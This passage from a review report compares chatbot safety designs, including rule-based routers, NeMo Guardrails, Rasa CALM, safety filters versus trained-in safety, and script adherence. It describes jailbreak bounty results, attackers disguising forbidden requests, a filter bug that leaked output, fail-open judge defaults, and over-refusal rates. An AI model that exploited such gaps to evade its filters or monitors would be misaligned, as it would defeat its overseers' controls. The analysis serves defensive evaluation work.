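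*SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the choice on risk. Its example is a chatbot that answers questions about HIV from two sources. One is a rule-based chatbot that can decline to answer and has 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations program on HIV and AIDS. The other is a language model, Llama 3 8B, which retrieves the two stored questions most similar to the user's and then writes its own answer. After the model drafts an answer, a router applies four tests to the question and the draft.

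1. The question's risk must not exceed 0.8.
2. The rule-based chatbot must already have answered at least 15 questions, so that the router has something to judge the model's record by.
3. A score that combines the model's confidence, its past agreement with verified answers and the risk of the question and draft together must exceed 0.5.
4. If a verified answer is available for comparison, the draft's similarity to it must exceed 0.6. If none is available, the draft passes.

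The user sees the draft only if it passes all four. Otherwise the rule-based chatbot replies.

The risk estimates are less precise than the thresholds make them look, because the program bases them on keywords. For instance, "die" signals unacceptable risk and "medication" signals high risk, while everything except greetings and goodbyes starts out as limited risk. The question "Will I die if I miss a pill?" therefore goes to the rule-based chatbot. "Can I skip my pills this weekend?" is just as much a medical question, but unless "skip" or "pills" is on the list, it counts as limited risk and the draft could still be used.

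The later tests may also miss a bad answer to the question about missed doses. The program measures confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words, which Aydin and colleagues acknowledge is a poor guide to accuracy in question answering. It measures similarity by converting the draft and the stored answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and two texts on the same subject can get similar numbers even if one recommends what the other warns against. If the stored answers don't cover missed doses, the draft passes the fourth test without any comparison, on the grounds that the model has done well before on other questions.

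Even the verified route relies on a statistical classifier. The code fixes the wording of the 47 answers, but the rule-based chatbot is built with Rasa and trained on the question-answer pairs to predict which question the user is asking. It can therefore give an accurate answer to a question the user didn't ask.

Aydin and colleagues leave a user evaluation to future work and give no failure rate for the chatbot's answers. They tested IBM's Granite Guardian, a language model trained to detect harmful content, as a possible replacement for the keyword list. They gave it the 47 UNAIDS questions, both with and without their answers, and it flagged four of them in at least one of those forms. One was about whether two people who both have HIV can safely have unprotected sex. An HIV service is meant to answer such questions, so blocking them would be a serious false refusal.

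### Models that work inside rules

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) introduced NVIDIA's toolkit in *NeMo Guardrails*. Developers write rules for the toolkit, including *flows*, short sequences such as "if the user asks about politics, say that the chatbot cannot answer". The toolkit handles each turn in three stages.

1. The program finds the sample messages most similar to the user's, and the model uses them to write a short label for the message, such as "ask about politics".
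2. If the label matches a flow, code takes the next step from that flow. If it doesn't, the model decides on a next step itself.
3. The model writes a reply to fit the step.

Suppose a user asks which party has the better tax plan. If the model labels this "ask about politics", the flow calls for a refusal and the model only words it. But the model writes the label itself and does not have to pick one from a list. If it writes "ask about taxes", no flow matches, so the developer's rule about politics never runs and the model may answer the question.

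The freedom in the second stage is deliberate. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel chatbot whose developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets. When a user wants a flight, the model should generate a similar flow. The developer doesn't have to write a second flow, but nobody has approved the steps for booking a flight.

The labels varied in tests on banking questions. GPT-3.5, for example, produced such varied labels that Rebedea and colleagues suggest accepting similar labels as well as exact matches. They also found that each label needed at least three sample messages for good performance. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), an outside analysis, likewise concludes that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on how well it finds the nearest samples.

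NeMo Guardrails can also filter messages and drafts by asking a judge model a yes-or-no question. For the output filter, the judge model checks whether the draft is legal, ethical and harmless. In a test with GPT-3.5, the input and output filters together blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the filters, the model blocked 93% of harmful requests. The requests came from existing datasets, so the test didn't include attacks adapted to the filters. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety and recommend combining it with a model trained to behave well. The three stages also roughly triple the cost and the waiting time.

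The code for the output filter, as published in the paper in 2023, checks whether the letters "no" appear anywhere in the judge's answer. If they do, it returns "false" and the draft is to be blocked; otherwise it returns "true". An empty or garbled answer therefore counts as approval, while "Yes, this is not harmful" counts as disapproval because "not" contains "no". The accompanying text reverses the return values, giving "true" as the result when a reply breaks the policy. Reading the description is therefore no substitute for testing the filter, because a developer who relied on the description would misunderstand what the filter did.

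*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes Rasa's CALM, which gives the model much less freedom. The model translates each user message into commands from a list of seven. These start or cancel a task, fill in a value, ask the user to clarify, hand over to a person, or handle small talk and questions for a knowledge base. Code checks the commands and then runs the task's flow, using prewritten templates for the questions to the user.

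For example, a bank customer writes, "I want to transfer $55 to John". The model returns three commands, which start the transfer flow, set the recipient to John and set the amount to 55. The simplest flow in the paper gets the recipient, gets the amount and then makes the transfer. Because the customer has already given both values, the program goes straight to the transfer. If the customer had left out the amount, the program would have sent the template "How much do you want to send?" If a customer writes only "card", the model can return the clarify command with three possible tasks, and the program asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel the card.

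In these tasks, code decides both the wording and the order of steps. The model can start flows and fill in values, but its commands cannot rewrite a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user therefore cannot override the business logic by slipping instructions to the model. *ADL* (2025), which presents a rival language for building chatbots, also describes CALM as strictly following its predefined logic.

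That guarantee covers the steps but not the values that go into them. If the model sets the amount to 550, the program accepts it as a valid number, and the simplest flow doesn't ask the customer to confirm it. Bocklisch and colleagues show the model correctly recording "yes" when a user answers "sadly" to the question of whether they are traveling in economy class. Older classifiers have great difficulty with such answers. But the model's ability to interpret them adds to the risk, because it can also infer something the user did not mean.

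Commercial platforms have also returned to explicit scripts. Salesforce's Agent Script, introduced in 2025, lets developers combine fixed conditions and sequences with plain-language instructions for a model. Here too, only the steps that the developer has fixed in code are guaranteed, and the model's interpretation of the instructions can still vary.

### When no rule applies

The part with the last word can change from one message to the next, depending on whether the designers foresaw the message.

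| System | When a rule or stored answer fits | When none fits |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline training agent | Rules choose what the child expresses, the model words it | The model writes freely |
| SafeGenChat | The user gets the verified answer or a draft close to it | A draft can pass without comparison |
| NeMo Guardrails | The developer's flow sets the next step | The model decides the next step |
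| Rasa CALM | The flow sets the steps, templates supply the words | The program can ask what the user means or bring in a person |

Three of the four systems control their replies to unforeseen messages less tightly than their replies to foreseen ones. This makes the chatbot more flexible and is reasonable where mistakes do little harm. Where mistakes can do serious harm, the program needs to be more cautious when no rule covers a message. Handschuh and colleagues show how to do that in three of the patterns in their catalogue. They have run a program for the first, "Rules Steer the Model", with a live model, but have checked their programs for the other two only against recorded replies.

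**Rules Steer the Model** resembles the camp chatbot. Rules determine the current question, one model phrases it, and a judge model decides whether the user has answered. It differs in that the judge can also return "unclear", and the conversation can pass to a person if a question stays unanswered. In the catalogue's example, a university chatbot asks which master's program an applicant means, and the applicant replies, "the Master". The judge decides this doesn't answer the question, so the chatbot asks again. If the second attempt also fails, an admissions officer takes over, whereas the camp chatbot would have moved to the next question. The verdicts are "answered" and "not answered" instead of "yes" and "no", so that the judge doesn't confuse its verdict with a user's "no".

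**Model Selects, Rules Write**, the pattern in which the model picks numbered passages for the program to print, also covers sums of money. To state an application fee of 250 Swiss francs, the model writes the words before and after a gap without being given the amount. The program fills in the amount and rejects any wording that contains a digit, so the model cannot add its own figure in numerals. But the model could still write "The refundable application fee is" before the gap, and the program would accept it even if the university never refunds the fee. A fully prewritten sentence is safer where the surrounding words matter as much as the number.

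**Fail-Safe Union** combines several checks by always taking the strictest result. In the catalogue's example, a program can release, hold or block a payment. Rules check the amount and the recipient, and a language model reads the stated purpose. One payment of 8,400 comes with a note saying that the chief executive has approved it by phone and that the clerk should not call back. The rules hold it because it exceeds a limit of 5,000. If the amount had been 4,800, the rules would have released it, but the model could still have held it because of the suspicious note. If the model doesn't respond, or returns something unreadable, the program holds the payment.

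This last rule is easy to get wrong. Handschuh and colleagues report that one system built for a hackathon recorded "yes" when it could not reach its judge, and another recorded "clean" when it could not read a reply. The published output filter for NeMo Guardrails had the same fault. SafeGenChat's fourth test also treats a missing comparison as a pass, but this is a milder case because the draft has already passed three other tests.

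Fail-Safe Union accumulates false refusals, as any set of layered checks does, and it works only if the stricter result is the safer one. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using it where caution does harm, as when a system holds back an emergency call. A chatbot for people in distress often faces this problem, since blocking a reply may leave someone without help. The fallback then has to offer help, such as a phone number or a person to talk to.

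All of these patterns still require checking what the model returns. The catalogue describes how to handle each of its six kinds of faulty reply, and this table applies those methods to the bank transfer.

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The model writes a sentence instead of a command | Ask the model again, naming the problem, up to a limit |
| Not grounded | The model names a recipient the customer never mentioned | Reject the statement |
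| Not allowed | The model requests a task the bank has not permitted | Refuse and tell the model why |
| Incomplete | The model gives no amount | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown |
| Failed call | The model does not respond | Stop and record the reason |
| Plausible but wrong | The customer has two contacts called John and the model picks the wrong one | Compare with a source, use a second reader or ask a person |

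Code can recognize the first five, at least when it has access to the customer's message and the bank's rules. The sixth passes all these tests, because the command has the right format, names a real contact and requests a permitted task. The most important errors in the published systems are of this kind. For example, the camp judge's "yes" to "because" was a valid verdict, and "ask about taxes" would be a sensible label for a question about tax plans.

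Comparing the output with a source helps, but a language model usually has to make the comparison. Rebedea and colleagues tested such a check on answers paired with source passages. A model had rewritten half of the answers so that they looked similar but were no longer supported by the passages. The check was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the bank transfer, the customer is a better source than any stored text because they know which John they meant. A fixed confirmation step that shows the full name and the amount before any money moves would let them catch the mistake.

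## Experiments comparing safety filters with safety trained into the model

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook compared filters with safety training on BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation. The filters worked better. Researchers have rarely compared the two directly in newer experiments. They usually test safety-trained models alone or with filters added.

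### One classifier used in two ways

BlenderBot's language model learned to converse largely from Reddit and tended to agree with whatever the user said. When one user claimed to make fun of old people, it replied, "Old people are gross, I agree." To prevent such replies, Xu and colleagues trained a *classifier*, a smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and used it in two ways.

In their two-stage design, the classifier works as a filter, checking the user's message and the model's draft. If it flags either one, the program sends a fallback, which is either a canned apology or a change of subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. One filtered version answered the remark about old people by offering to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

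The "baked-in" design uses the classifier only during training. Wherever the classifier flags a message or a reply in the training conversations, the researchers replace the reply with a fallback text. For example, where one speaker answered an insult about a man's looks with another insult, they replaced the answer with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The model learns from these altered conversations and then runs without a filter.

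The main test used 180 dialogues in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. Other raters compared each system with the original model in ordinary conversation and chose the one they would rather talk to for a long time. A score of 50% means they chose the two equally often.

| System | Acceptable replies | Replies most people would find unsafe | Raters who preferred it to the original | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
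|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 12.2% | – | – |
| Filter, first classifier | 87.2% | 3.3% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Baked-in, first classifier | 75.6% | 7.8% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Filter, second classifier | 83.9% | 3.3% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Baked-in, second classifier | 78.3% | 9.4% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Filter, classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 0.6% | 47% | 0.3% |

The fairest comparisons are between systems that used the same classifier. With the first classifier, the filter produced 157 acceptable replies out of 180 and baked-in training produced 136. With the second, which was also trained on automatically labeled conversations, the figures were 151 and 141, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter should do somewhat better because it applies the classifier to every draft, while a trained model only imitates the classifier's outputs, and does so imperfectly.

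The first filter had a lead but also made false refusals. It changed the subject in 2.6% of replies in ordinary conversation, while its baked-in counterpart never did. Raters showed no significant preference between the original model and any system in the table. They did prefer the original to a baked-in model that used the canned apology, which only 40% favored.

The classifier in the table's best filter was also trained on about 5,000 additional dialogues of the same kind as the test dialogues. Nobody built a baked-in model from that classifier, so the filter's score of 94.4% reflects better training data as well as the choice of design.

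The test set was reasonably even-handed, since workers had produced 30 dialogues with each of six chatbots, of which two had filters, two had safety trained into the model and two had neither. But each system only had to continue a fixed conversation, so nobody probed the finished systems for their own weaknesses. Some plainly unsafe replies also got through. When asked whether it had a least favorite country, the best filtered system replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. Adding a second filter for sensitive topics such as politics and medical advice raised the share of acceptable replies to 96.6%, but the system then changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary replies.

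Xu and colleagues trained another baked-in model from scratch with the changes of subject included, and its results depended heavily on the test. When it continued Reddit conversations, it changed the subject 97.2% of the time, and an automatic check flagged only 0.1% of its replies. On the 180 provocations, however, people accepted just 68.3% of its replies, a lower share than for either fine-tuned model.

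Xu and colleagues saw advantages in both designs. A filter's classifier can be replaced with a better one without retraining the chatbot. But a filter takes extra computing power, makes a model harder to share, and gives no protection if someone who downloads the model leaves it out. This last objection is serious for models that anyone can download, but hardly applies to a company running a chatbot on its own servers. They also thought that a conversational model should eventually be able to recognize unsafe replies by itself. For the time being, they recommended the filter trained on provocations.

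### Training that overuses the safe reply

By 2023 the group had a larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website and could train on what real users wrote. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of users were hostile or were trying to trick the chatbot. They tested baked-in safety again in a smaller version of the model, using one classifier to estimate the share of replies that people would rate as good and another to estimate the share that were safe.

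In the first experiment, a single message replaced every unsafe reply in the training data: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.4%. But the share of good replies in a sample of conversations fell from 90.4% to 39.7%, because the model had started sending the message in harmless conversations too. The message appeared so often in training that the model did not learn to connect it with particular situations.

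Two changes corrected this. The researchers wrote several versions of the message and had a program insert the subject the user had raised, which brought good replies back to 87.7%. They then added examples of the safe message appearing after harmless remarks and trained the model to make the message less likely in those cases. Good replies returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations still counted as safe. When the researchers had only penalized unsafe replies, without giving the model anything to say instead, safe replies in the hostile conversations rose to just 64.8% and the model often became incoherent.

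End-to-end fine-tuning can therefore produce false refusals on a large scale, and training on harmless cases as well as dangerous ones fixes this. The near-perfect safety scores are less informative than they look because the classifier that scored the replies had also selected the unsafe training examples. A model that had learned the classifier's mistakes would still score well. In 2020 the group had warned against testing filtered systems this way and had used human judges instead.

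The public chatbot kept a filter as a "second line of defense", and its results show the problem with testing a filter on easy cases. The filter was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a classifier catches more unsafe messages and raises fewer false alarms. It scored between 80 and 94 on four standard datasets but only 51 on conversations from the website. The filter had already been running on the website, so the chatbot's unsafe replies in that data were ones it had missed. After retraining on website conversations, it scored 98, but that test also used conversations from the website.

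### Trained models in longer conversations

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. The researchers wrote 1,300 combinations of a user, a companion character and a situation. One language model played the user and tried to elicit a particular kind of harmful behavior, while the model under test received only its character description and the conversation. A judge model labeled whether the behavior had occurred, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 390 dialogues.

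On average across the ten models, 9.8% of conversations with one exchange were unsafe, rising to 19.7% with three exchanges, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 1.2% to 5.4%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went from 23.0% to 57.9%. In 84% of the unsafe conversations with seven exchanges, the first failure came after the opening reply, so a test with single messages would have missed most of these failures.

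Failures nevertheless accumulated more slowly than they would if each exchange carried an independent risk. If each of seven exchanges had an independent 23.0% chance of being unsafe, 84% of Qwen3-32B's conversations would have been unsafe, but the observed figure was 58%. Some situations were probably difficult throughout and others easy, so extra exchanges in the easy ones would add little risk.

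The definition of "unsafe" is broad, covering not only encouraging suicide but also dismissing the user's feelings and being unfaithful as a romantic partner. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed 27% of the infidelity tests, for instance by having its character declare love for someone else. The results also depend on which model simulates the user. In a smaller trial with three of the models, the unsafe share was 18.7% when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash simulated the user and 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it provoked the most failures, so the rates reflect persistent pressure rather than typical use.

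Training can do much better on a narrower task. Anthropic (2026) reports that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false voting information, and refused one of 300 legitimate ones. By the rule of three, 300 safe responses out of 300 are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. In longer conversations with a simulated user who tried to get around the rules, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout in 98% to 99% of cases, compared with 87% to 93% for Haiku 4.5. It did less well as a coding agent without additional safeguards. It refused 84.3% of harmful requests, such as requests for malware, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security work.

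Liao and colleagues also used the companions' failures to train a filter, called CompanionGuard, which reads the conversation so far and judges whether the latest reply is safe. On 857 held-out examples, it wrongly flagged 27% of the safe replies and, judging from its other scores, missed about 26% of the unsafe ones. If each reply in a harmless seven-reply conversation had an independent 27% chance of being blocked, nearly nine in ten such conversations would have at least one reply wrongly blocked. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, because each safe example in the test ended just before a conversation turned unsafe, which made it harder to classify.

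The CompanionGuard filter may also have learned patterns specific to the simulated conversations. It was tested on 1,391 real conversations with companions and caught only about a third of the harmful ones, judging by its published scores, while wrongly flagging about 8% of the rest. General-purpose models were slightly better at separating safe from unsafe on the simulated data. GPT-5.6 Luna reached an F1 score of 78.6 without special training, compared with 77.5 for CompanionGuard, though CompanionGuard was better at identifying the kind of harm.

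These results can't be combined to estimate how often unsafe replies would get past the filter in a companion chatbot. Liao and colleagues never ran the filter with any of the models during a conversation, where blocking a reply would have changed what followed. They also tested the filter on failures by unfiltered models, so the test doesn't measure how well it works when users adapt to it.

### Filters around a model with safety training

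*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test of the filter's contribution. The researchers, at Anthropic, put input and output filters around the company's own models. The output filter reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both filters on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The filters targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not offensive language.

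Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a method that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic then ran a sample of the participants' prompts through four versions of the system.

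| Version of the system | Prompts that obtained harmful detail |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Filters thus removed most of the failures that training had left. But the prompts came from people trying to get past the filters, so the test was severe for the filters. The prompts also make training look weak, because many participants had reworded their questions to seem harmless, which left a trained model little to refuse. This rewording probably also explains why the prompts so seldom worked on the model with no safety training.

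The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is far too much for practical use. An improved version refused about 1.7% and let through even fewer of the sampled prompts, although the participants had not attacked that version.

A second experiment used artificial prompts about chemical weapons and a newer Claude model. With safety training alone, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when filters were added. The 86% is a poor measure of the model's general safety, because the researchers had first discarded every prompt that failed against a model without safety training. On a sample of real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. They also required 23.7% more computation.

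One apparently successful attack on the prototype was due to a programming mistake. The output filter correctly flagged the reply, but the surrounding software kept sending text, up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), before it stopped. The design guarantees that a flagged reply never reaches the user only if the code implements it correctly, and here an attack revealed that it didn't.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal numbers as it writes, screens every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and the program combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional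 Classifiers*, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for one of the company's larger models.

Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on an earlier pair of filters. A serious weakness means a method that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, so these figures don't show how often single messages got past the filters. The improvement is uncertain because, with only one finding, the true rate could be as high as 28 per million attempts, which is above the 19 per million measured for the earlier filters. The two systems also protected different models, and the tests used different questions and rewards.

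### Whether the filter is independent of the model

Two checks help most when they fail on different messages, as the escape calculations earlier in the report showed. The filters in these experiments are less independent than they might seem. In the 2020 comparison, the same classifier served as the filter and provided the training signal for the baked-in model. If it misclassified an unsafe remark as safe, the filter would let the remark through and training would not teach the model to avoid it. Anthropic's prototype filters were further-trained copies of the model they guarded.

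A filter can still be useful when it shares an origin with the model it guards. The copies caught most of the prompts that the guarded model answered, probably because they had been trained for a different task. A filter only has to detect whether a request is dangerous, whereas a model trained to be helpful also has to weigh that danger against the request's usefulness.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between checks more directly, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. They compared scores from a larger and a smaller external classifier and from a probe inside the guarded model. The larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, although all three had been trained on largely the same data. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The information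 a check uses may therefore matter more than whether the check is a separate model. Yang's comparison of text-matching rules with judge models also suggested this.

Running checks in sequence saves money, but later checks can't catch what the first one misses. *Exstill* (2026) notes that when laboratories screen traffic, the stronger classifier checks only the part that the cheap one flags. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning-based check examines, and sometimes runs that check in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. A check that finishes after the user has read a reply can help detect misuse, but it can't stop that reply from reaching the user.

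### Using both

A filter can only block messages, so adding one to a trained model cannot create an escape on any single message unless the fallback is itself unsafe. Whether it is worth adding depends on how many escapes it prevents and how many false refusals it causes. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's newest filters would refuse at most 500 harmless queries in a million, a small drawback compared with the benefit of making weapons information harder to obtain. CompanionGuard's 27% false-refusal rate would be hard to accept even if it were considerably lower in ordinary conversation, since companion chatbots are supposed to keep talking to people who are upset.

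The experiments show less about what safety training adds to a filter. In the 2020 test, Xu and colleagues did not combine a filter with a model that had safety trained into it. Sharma and colleagues did not report how well their filters would protect a model with no safety training, so their comparison cannot show how much the model and the filters each contributed to the final 0.5%.

The best available hint comes from the BlenderBot website in 2023, where the old and new versions of the model ran behind the same improved filter. Users marked 0.15% of the old version's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new version's. Training may have removed some of what the filter missed, but the comparison covers fewer than a thousand conversations, and users rarely left feedback. Xu and colleagues had also trained the new version to give better replies in general, which may have reduced complaints.

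Anthropic uses both safety filters and safety training, with the strictest controls where a single failure could do the most harm. It released Haiku 5.5 with automated filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. On the election tests, by contrast, the model did at least as well without added instructions as with the website's standing instructions.

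## Experiments on following a script or protocol

A chatbot can fail by leaving out a required question, even if it never gives a forbidden reply. For example, a telephone triage service has to ask about emergency signs before it offers a routine appointment. If the list of steps is written in code, the program cannot skip one. Recent experiments test whether a model does as well when it is given the script in its prompt or trained on it, and what happens when code and a model are combined.

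### A counseling script in four chatbots

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots that encourage people to be more active. Fifteen specialists with degrees in psychology had written 1,876 lines of dialogue on 26 topics, drawing on cognitive behavioral therapy and on motivational interviewing, in which a counselor helps clients find their own reasons to change. The lines form branching trees. In one of them, the chatbot asks how confident the user is of reaching tomorrow's step goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the user answers 7, it asks why they chose 7 and not 5, and then what would have to change to make it a 9.

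The first chatbot, built with Rasa, sent only scripted lines. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the topic and a description of it but no script. The third was GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts and given the same short prompt. The fourth was GPT-4o with the script supplied during the conversation.

The paper's descriptions of the fourth chatbot conflict. According to the main text, the model received only the valid next steps at each turn. But the published prompt contains every path through the topic, instructs the model to find its place in the tree, and lets it adapt when nothing matches. If no code selected the valid steps, the chatbot was a prompted model rather than a layered system, and nothing guaranteed that it would stay on the script.

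Each of 43 participants tried all four chatbots in a 30-minute online session and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics finished | Empathy | Counseling method | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 98.81% | 100% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o alone | 12.62% | 85.71% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.24% | 71.43% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
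| GPT-4o with the script supplied | 96.42% | 97.62% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

GPT-4o never saw the script, so the 12.62% shows only how rarely it happened to ask the questions that the specialists would have asked. The fine-tuned model asked many more of them but still left out about three in ten, and it finished the fewest topics. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model with the tree trained into its weights has trouble when users say something unexpected. Participants could ask questions outside the script, and one praised the chatbot that was given the script for answering such questions and then returning to the topic.

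Even the rule-based chatbot left out a small share of the scripted questions, although it finished every topic. A Rasa program has to classify each answer before it selects a branch, so a few misclassified answers could explain the omissions.

The ratings do not reliably show whether a chatbot followed the script. Participants gave the rule-based chatbot and GPT-4o alone the same score for counseling method, although one had asked nearly eight times as many of the scripted questions as the other. The score was based on items such as whether the chatbot made the participant feel hopeful about changing, and users who don't know what is in the script cannot tell when a question has been left out.

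GPT-4o with the supplied script did significantly better than the rule-based chatbot on five of eight measures, including all three in the table. The other two versions of GPT-4o beat the rule-based chatbot only on empathy. Sun and colleagues conclude that models aligned with expert scripts outperform both rules and an unaligned model. This holds for the prompted version but hardly for the fine-tuned one.

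None of these measures concerns harm, and no expert assessed the replies for safety. A chatbot could ask 96% of the scripted questions and still give dangerous advice between them. Sun and colleagues recommend live monitoring and a fallback for high-risk situations.

A second study, in which 21 people used chatbots on their phones for ten days, tested whether specialists could write less. In the new version, one call to a model picks the next move, which can be a question, advice or a reflection of what the user said. A second call writes the reply. It paraphrases the specialists' wording for questions and advice but composes reflections freely. This version needs only 704 of the 1,876 lines, or 37.5%.

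All 21 participants used the rule-based chatbot for five days. For the other five days, one group used GPT-4o with the full script and the other used GPT-4o with a partial script. The two GPT-4o versions got similar ratings, such as 3.83 and 3.90 for counseling method, and none of the differences were significant. But with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study doesn't report what share of the scripted questions were asked, so it cannot show that the partial script kept the conversation on track. Daily steps rose with both GPT-4o versions and fell with the rule-based chatbot, but step counts from so few people over five days depend a lot on chance.

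The models also had difficulty choosing the next move. On one set of human counseling transcripts, GPT-4 matched the counselor's move 50.0% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4o 63.6%. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because several moves may suit the same moment. That reasoning works for encouraging someone to walk more, but less well for triage, where the protocol often allows only one correct next question.

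### Protocols of up to 96 questions

The longest topic in the counseling script has 47 questions, and a single conversation may cover only some of them. To test longer protocols, Handschuh and colleagues used artificial intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. Their layered version used the Rules Steer the Model pattern, and the rules also made the final decision. They compared it with a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it replies. This model received all the rules in its prompt and applied them itself.

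The layered version reached the right decision in all 770 runs. The model alone did about as well with up to 48 questions, getting at least 58 of 60 runs right at each length, but got only 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96.

This drop was too sudden to come from a constant risk of error per question. A risk of 0.7% per question would produce about 38 correct runs out of 60 at 64 questions and 31 at 96, close to the actual results. But it would produce only 43 at 48 questions, where the model had at least 58 correct runs. A developer who tested the model on 48 questions would have had little warning of the drop at 64.

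Of the model's 50 errors at the two longest lengths, 45 were unsafe. Random errors would have been split more evenly between too much caution and too little. One possible reason for the imbalance is that the model detects no cause for concern when it overlooks a rule, just as when it receives a reassuring answer.

Reasoning made a large difference to the model working alone. With reasoning off, the model got 10 of 30 conversations right by itself and 30 of 30 with the rules controlling the conversation. Handschuh and colleagues also tried six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights that can run on local computers. None met the required standard alone. With rules in control, a model with 9 billion weights was good enough for single decisions.

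The pattern was similar when the task was reading documents. A model working alone at a low reasoning setting was asked for complete lists from 100 agreements and got none of six exactly right. The layered version, in which the model extracted the facts and then rules compiled the lists, answered all ten of its questions correctly. But when the task was to review only five clearly written documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the layered version, and took a third of the time.

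Handschuh and colleagues built the rule engine used in these tests, and most of their measurements come from synthetic protocols and a single family of models. They fixed the designs and criteria before the runs, which kept them from choosing favorable measures afterwards, and they report the cases where the model alone did better. By the rule of three, 770 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.4%, but only for interviews like the synthetic ones, since real callers ramble, contradict themselves and answer questions they were not asked.

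### A fault in the judge

In the same group's test of telephone triage, the model alone initially did better than the layered version. Each was run 280 times with 14 simulated callers, and the model alone was right in 274 runs and the layered version in 243.

All 37 errors came from one fault in the judge model. Handschuh and colleagues found it by reading the recorded verdicts and reasons, and corrected it in one place. The layered version then got 278 of 280 right, but this alone is weak evidence because they had used the same callers to find the fault. With new callers, it got 199 of 200 right, about as accurate as the model alone and at a lower cost per call.

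The rules had worked correctly throughout, but the verdicts they were applied to were wrong. Because every call relied on the same judge, one fault produced dozens of errors. The records made the fault easy to find and fix, which is much harder when a model makes the whole decision internally. But the comparison after the correction is slightly uneven, because Handschuh and colleagues report no similar revision of the prompt for the model working alone. Such a revision might have removed some of that model's six errors too.

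A check can also be too strict for the model it is applied to. In a test of extracting facts from documents, a model with 8 billion weights got 60% right on its own and 45% inside the layered system. The rules accepted a fact only if the model supplied an exact supporting quotation, so the system often rejected correct facts because the model had misquoted the text.

### Training a model on 70 triage rules

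In *Guideline-as-Oracle*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used triage rules to train a model instead of running them as code. They turned guidance from the American Academy of Ophthalmology into a table of 70 rules for telephone calls about eye problems. Each rule assigns certain symptoms to one of three levels: emergent, urgent or routine. Language models then wrote 3,000 example calls from the table. Each call was given the level of the most severe rule used to write it, so no one had to label the calls by hand. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights on the nurse's side of these calls.

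The test used simulated callers based on 201 Reddit posts about eye problems. The model had to question each caller and then state an urgency level. In the reference labels, 42 cases were emergencies, 47 were urgent and 112 were routine.

| System | Agreed with the reference level | Emergencies recognized, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "routine" | 55.7% | 0 |
| 9-billion-weight model before training | 61.7% | 4 |
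| The same model after training | 74.1% | 29 |
| The same model, trained a second time from the start | 73.1% | 33 |
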